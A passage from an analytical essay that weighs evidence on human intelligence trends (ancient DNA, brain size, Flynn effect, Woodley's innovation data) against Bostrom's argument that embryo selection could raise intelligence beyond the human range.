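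These results challenge Crabtree's view that selection weakened after people took up farming. Dutchen (2026), in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, reports that it sped up. However, the results don't settle the question of rare harmful mutations, because genetic scores are based mostly on common variants.

A shift of one standard deviation in a score corresponds to a much smaller shift in the trait, so it doesn't show that people became 15 IQ points cleverer. If the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ, the shift corresponds to about 3.4 points among living people. Even that number may mean little for people who lived 8,000 years ago, when nobody went to school and a variant might have spread because it helped people resist a disease. Dutchen notes that it isn't yet clear what made each variant useful in prehistoric conditions.

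The long-term change of one standard deviation in 10,000 years averages 0.001 standard deviations a decade. The Icelandic score for education has been falling ten times as fast. If that continued, it would undo a change of the same size in about 1,000 years. The comparison is rough because the scores aren't identical, but it shows how the Icelandic decline can be fast for evolution and still too slow to notice in a lifetime. It also shows that selection can continue in one direction for a very long time without being permanent.

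### Trends in brain size

Skulls provide another long record, but researchers disagree about how brain size has changed. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that human brains grew for most of the past two million years, then began shrinking about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people needed less brain tissue once groups could share knowledge and divide up decisions, and drew a comparison with the brains of ants that live in large colonies.

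Villmoare and Grabowski disputed in a 2022 reply that brains had shrunk. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the past 100 years, leaving few from the period when the shrinking was supposed to have started, so a few unusual skulls could create an apparent turning point. When Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data, they found no shrinkage in the past 30,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues answered in 2023 that other collections of skulls show a decrease, and that the open questions are when and why it happened.

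On the generous assumption that a 20% larger brain would add about 10 IQ points, a 10% shrinkage would lower IQ by only about 5 points, so the dispute has limited importance for intelligence. Part of any shrinkage could also reflect smaller bodies, since larger people tend to have larger brains.

Human brains seem to have grown during the twentieth century. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants Born 1930 to 1970* (DeCarli et al., 2024) compared brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Massachusetts. Those born in the 1970s had about 6.6% more space inside their skulls than those born in the 1930s. This space stays nearly the same size when the brain shrinks in old age, so the difference isn't just due to the participants' ages.

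The participants were mostly white, healthy and well educated, so other groups may have changed by a different amount. Natural selection could not have produced a difference this large in 40 years. Better nutrition and fewer childhood illnesses are more likely causes. By the same generous conversion, the extra volume would correspond to about 3 IQ points.

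## Does the argument need human intelligence to be rising?

None of the four premises in Bostrom's argument is about a trend in human intelligence. Embryo selection compares possible siblings, so it can raise intelligence as much in a country where intelligence test scores are falling as in one where they are rising. A critic can still bring the trend into the argument in three ways.

The critic may think the twentieth-century rise was our reason for believing that intelligence can keep increasing. If the rise was illusory or has ended, we lose that reason. The critic may also worry that a falling average would be a worse starting point, so that enhancement would only make up for what the population was losing. Or the critic may worry that a less able population might fail to invent enhancement in the first place.

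### Bostrom's replies in 2002

Bostrom (2002) discussed the worry about capacity in *Existential Risks*, twelve years before his book. He used "crunch" for a future in which people survive but never develop much greater abilities. Possible causes included exhausted resources, a world government that stops technological progress, and "dysgenic" pressures, meaning selection that lowers inherited ability. He wrote that an advanced society may need a large enough share of talented people, and that in some places intellectual achievement seemed to go with having fewer children. He thought that over a long period, humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species.

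He offered three reassurances. IQ scores had risen dramatically for a century, though he added that nobody had settled whether this reflected a real gain in important abilities. Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence. And natural evolution was too slow to have much effect before other developments made the issue irrelevant.

The first reassurance, that scores were rising, has held up worst. Scores have since stopped rising in much of northern Europe, and even a continued rise wouldn't have ruled out a decline in inherited ability. Bostrom's caveat has held up better, because researchers still disagree about how much of the rise was a gain in ability.

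He was too optimistic about the speed of genetic technology. The first child selected on several polygenic scores was born about 18 years later, and a typical couple can still expect a gain of only 2 or 3 IQ points.

The claim that evolution is too slow has held up well. If inherited ability is falling by 0.2 points a decade, as a rough estimate suggests, it has dropped by about half a point since 2002. Ancient DNA also supports the claim, since the genetic scores that now predict cognitive performance took about ten thousand years to shift by one standard deviation. Akbari and colleagues found that strongly selected variants were three to eight times as likely as comparable ones to affect blood, immunity and inflammation, but no more likely to affect mental and psychiatric traits. Selection on cognition therefore probably worked through many small shifts rather than a few fast ones.

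The claim also assumes that the other developments will arrive. Bostrom argues elsewhere that social and technological change now matters more than biological evolution because it happens faster. In 2002 he thought crunches were much less likely than sudden extinction, but added that we would have to look at them more closely if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

### Past gains as evidence

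Bostrom's book rests its case for premises 1 and 2 mainly on genetic selection. It doesn't depend on the argument that, because scores rose by 3 points a decade for most of a century, intelligence can rise and can keep rising until it passes the human range.

The trend has little bearing on whether selection works. Evidence changes the odds of a claim according to the rule

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false).

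The fall in Finnish conscripts' scores after 1997 would have been about equally likely whether or not genetic selection can raise intelligence, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds that selection works hardly change. The same is true of the earlier rise. The rise did show that a population's average performance can change greatly without genetic change, which gives premise 1 a little support where nutrition and schooling are poor. It gives premise 2 almost no support, because it didn't produce people beyond the previous human range. The comparison of siblings is much better evidence about selection, and it doesn't depend on the direction of the trend.

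Bostrom does appeal to a much older rise, the growth of intelligence in the human lineage. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he gives two reasons for caution about such appeals. He criticises the view that evolution's past success is a good reason to expect further success, which he calls Panglossian after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*.

One reason is that the success may have been luck. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began before anyone evolved who could think about the question. Everyone who could think about it would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long record of progress. We would therefore see such a record whether intelligence was likely to evolve or extremely unlikely to. The other reason is that progress might not continue, even if it was nearly inevitable in the past.

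Both are reasons to doubt that intelligence will rise by itself. They are much weaker objections to premise 2, which requires only that people can raise intelligence.

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom doesn't forecast that people will become less intelligent, either. He sets aside futures in which complexity declines and describes some in which abilities keep growing while everything we value disappears. In one, software copies of human minds hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, talking and decision-making, until no conscious minds are left. The outcome could therefore be terrible even if intelligence kept rising.

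Ancient DNA provides a clear example of a trend that reversed. A variant of the gene *TYK2* rose from almost nothing to about 9% of the gene pool between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. It then fell to about 3%, probably because people with two copies are extremely vulnerable to tuberculosis. Someone who extrapolated the rise 3,000 years ago would have been wrong about both the direction and the speed of later change.

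Someone can also support enhancement without believing in progress. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, argues that historical progress is an illusion and that we should be pessimistic about the future, but that there can still be a moral imperative to pursue enhancement. These positions are consistent, because if intelligence won't rise by itself, anyone who wants it to rise has more reason to intervene.

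### Enhancement against a falling average

A decline in human intelligence subtracts from what enhancement adds to a population's average. How much this matters depends on whether the average or the number of very able people is more important.

Suppose 1% of births gain 11.5 IQ points, which is Shulman and Bostrom's figure for choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect genetic score. The population mean rises by 0.115 points, too little for ordinary testing to detect. But if the parents are average and the spread stays the same, about 1.28% of the selected children will have IQs above 145, compared with 0.135% of other children. The number of people above 145 in that generation therefore rises by about 8%, and the number above 160 by about 18%. If the same total gain were spread evenly over every child, the number above 145 would rise by only 2.5%.

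A general loss of 3 IQ points in a decade, as large as the Flynn effect's usual gain, would cut the number of people above 145 by about half, far outweighing the 8% increase. A genetic loss of 0.2 points per decade would cut the number by about 4% each decade, so it would take roughly two decades to cancel the increase.

Selection could also continue in every generation, and children would inherit the genetic gains. Let *d* be the loss per decade, *T* the length of a generation in decades and *g* the gain per selected child. To keep the average steady, the share of births that parents must select is

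*u* = *d* × *T* ÷ *g*.

With generations of 25 years, *T* is 2.5. The last column uses 2.5 points, a more realistic gain for present technology:

| Loss per decade | Share of births needed, gain of 11.5 points | Share needed, gain of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 65% | Impossible |
| 0.3 points | 6.5% | 30% |
| 0.2 points | 4.3% | 20% |
| 0.04 points | 0.9% | 4% |

Present embryo selection couldn't stop even the slow genetic decline unless about a fifth of parents used it, so the critic is right that a small programme might not raise the population's average. A loss of 3 points a decade would be much too fast to be genetic, and the obvious response would be to find out what had gone wrong in schools, health or the tests themselves. A selected child would still do better on average than an unselected sibling.

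The decline matters much less to premise 2, which concerns the most able people rather than the average. At 0.2 points a decade, a laboratory that began iterated embryo selection 50 years from now would start 1 point lower. In the earlier example with Herasight's score, an eleventh round of selection would add about 3.2 points, enough to offset 160 years of decline. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, the extra round would take six months. The laboratory could also choose exceptional donors, whatever the population's average.

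The collective version of premise 3 is more sensitive to a decline in human intelligence, because it depends on how many people are enhanced and how able everyone is. Raising the average by 40 points would have given Earth about as many people of Newton's rank as the imaginary MegaEarth. If the average fell by 3 points a decade for 50 years before enhancement spread, the same 40-point gain would leave it only 25 points above today's. If it fell by 0.2 points a decade, the gain would still leave it 39 points above.

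### Woodley's evidence on innovation

The capacity reading is harder to answer by arithmetic, because a society can't benefit from a selection method it fails to invent. Woodley (2012), in *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, argued that changes in inherited ability explain much of the rise and fall of innovation. By genotypic intelligence he meant the intelligence people would show if they grew up in the best conditions.

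IQ tests did not exist in the fifteenth century, so Woodley estimated historical IQs. Kaplinski (2013) describes Woodley's method in *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, a set of slides on the paper of the same title. The figure for 1455, a European average of about 97, came from a computer model of natural selection. Woodley then estimated that the average rose to a peak in 1850, at 105 on a cautious estimate or 109.5 at most, and declined afterwards as abler people had fewer children.

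He compared these estimates with a measure of innovation from *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005). Huebner, a physicist, took 7,198 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The smooth curve Huebner fitted to the results peaked in 1873.

Over 56 decades, Woodley's two versions of genotypic IQ correlated with innovation at 0.876 and 0.866. They remained the strongest predictors when he added one factor combining wealth with the Flynn effect and another combining illiteracy with homicide. The Flynn effect correlated with wealth at 0.93 but had little connection with innovation. Woodley concluded that inherited ability drives innovation and that rising test scores hardly help.

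According to Kaplinski, a decline of 5 to 9 IQ points would have reduced the share of people with an IQ of 135 or above by about 55 to 75%. The arithmetic is right if the average fell to 100 from a peak of 105 or 109. In the slides, Kaplinski also concludes that a technological singularity is unlikely. If such a decline did happen, the critic would have a serious case that the West is losing the people who could invent enhancement.

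### Objections to Woodley's evidence

The correlation is much weaker evidence than 56 decades suggest. Both series rise for about four centuries, peak in the nineteenth and then fall, and any other quantity with that shape would also match them. When neighbouring values in a series are similar, each new decade adds little information. A common approximation for the effective number of independent observations is

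*n* × (1 − *ρ*₁*ρ*₂) ÷ (1 + *ρ*₁*ρ*₂),

where *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the correlations between neighbouring decades in each series. If both are 0.95, an illustrative value for curves this smooth, 56 decades are worth about three independent observations.

Woodley recognised the problem, so he split the data into periods of about 90 years, checked the direction of the correlation within each and added the period to his regression. This helps, but each period still contains only nine or ten decades of smoothly changing estimates. It also can't rule out another cause that rose and fell with the estimates. Kaplinski mentions one alternative explanation, that scientists had already picked the "low hanging fruit", which would make innovation per person fall even if ability stayed the same.

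The estimates of inherited ability are also uncertain. Slate Star Codex's *The Wisdom of the Ancients* (2013) objects that the decline Woodley and his colleagues later inferred from reaction times was too fast for evolution, but this objection is weaker against the 2012 paper. A loss of 5 points in 150 years is about 0.33 points a decade, close to the highest Icelandic estimate, though a loss of 9.5 points would be nearly twice as fast. A 5-point loss is therefore possible, but the innovation data can't confirm it because so many other things changed over the same period.

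The measure of innovation is also a problem, because the result depends heavily on what a historian chooses to count. For example, Huebner's source lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner mentions them to argue that the list overstates recent innovation and that the real decline was steeper.

Nova's *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005) reports that Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, proposed measuring capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation instead. Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) quotes another critic, who thinks advances in computing have become so gradual and abstract that people no longer notice them. Huebner replied that an innovation historians don't notice is probably minor. That inference is hasty, because historians writing in 2004 had over a century to judge the inventions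 of 1873 but only a few years to judge those of the 1990s.

Woodley did check other lists. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports correlations of about 0.85 or more with two independent indices, one of them based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. Woodley also made an index that divided the number of events by the population of developed countries only. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from one unusual list. But historians tend to share ideas about what was important, and one of the independent indices ends in 1950.

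Huebner also counted American patents. According to Reason (2005), patents per person peaked in 1915, had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Inherited ability can't have recovered in 14 years, so something else must have caused the rise. Changes in patent law may be part of the explanation, but they make patents a poor measure of ability in the earlier period too.

The most important objection to dividing by population is that inventing enhancement depends on how much useful research the world does in total, not per person. Huebner's fitted curve gives about 16 important developments a year per billion people in 1873 and 6 in 2000. Multiplying these rates by the world's population gives about 23 a year in 1873 and 36 in 2000. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth.

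If a population quadruples while the share of people with IQs above 135 falls by 75%, the number of such people stays the same. As countries grow richer, more of these people can also become researchers, and the Adam Smith Institute gives China and India as examples. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured could be due to harder problems, with no change in ability. Muthukrishna and Henrich's idea of a "collective brain" is another reason to doubt that innovation depends entirely on a talented few.

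Huebner suggests that the decline is happening because technology is nearing an economic limit or because inventors are reaching the limits of the human brain. He doesn't attribute it to genetics. If the brain is the limit, he thinks inventions such as artificial intelligence, better brains or a genetically engineered, highly intelligent organism could reverse the decline. A shortage of ability would make enhancement harder to invent but also more valuable.

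### When the trend would decide the matter

A simple model can estimate how fast and for how long intelligence would have to decline to prevent enhancement. Suppose, pessimistically, that only people with an IQ above 145 on today's scale can do the research, that the population doesn't grow and that average IQ keeps falling. The workforce then shrinks every decade, and the total work it can ever do is limited, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. The limit is about 210 years of work by today's workforce if the average falls by 0.2 points a decade, and about 14 years if it falls by 3 points a decade.

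| Work still needed, at today's pace | Time taken if the average falls 0.2 points a decade | Time taken if it falls 3 points a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 30 years | 32 years | Never finished |
| 100 years | 132 years | Never finished |
| 250 years | Never finished | Never finished |

If powerful enhancement needs about 30 years of work, the estimated genetic decline would delay it by about two years. A loss of 3 IQ points a decade would prevent it only if the loss continued for generations. After 50 years, the average would be 85 on today's scale. No country has recorded a fall in general ability that large, and the comparison of Norwegian brothers suggests that recent declines have environmental causes, which people may be able to reverse.

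The number of researchers can matter more than their inherited ability. In this model, a loss of 0.2 points a decade shrinks the workforce by about 0.4% a year. If the number of researchers grew by 1% a year for other reasons, that growth would more than offset the loss. A 0.5% annual drop in their number, caused by falling birth rates or funding, would do more damage than the genetic decline.

The trend could also be decisive if innovation needs some minimum number of very able people. With eight billion people and an average IQ of 100, about 250,000 would score above 160. If the world average fell by 0.2 points a decade, that number would drop to about 79,000 after 200 years, 12,000 after 500 years and fewer than 400 after 1,000. Nobody knows whether enhancement requires such people, or how many. But unless the world is already close to the minimum, a decline this slow would take centuries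 to bring the number down to it.

A delay that long would probably need another cause, such as a permanent ban, the collapse of industrial civilisation or the static world government that Bostrom lists among his crunches. Inherited ability would then become a serious concern, because a society would lose 20 points over 1,000 years at the same rate of decline.

The decline probably wouldn't stay constant for so long. Bostrom pointed out in a 2004 paper that people today have far fewer children than they could support, because our ancestors evolved a desire for sex and for looking after children rather than for having as many descendants as possible. If technology and society stopped changing, he expects people would evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to birth control, and he thinks cultural change might produce the same result sooner. If that desire spread among able people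 as well as others, the link between ability and small families could weaken or disappear. The link already varies between countries and between men and women.
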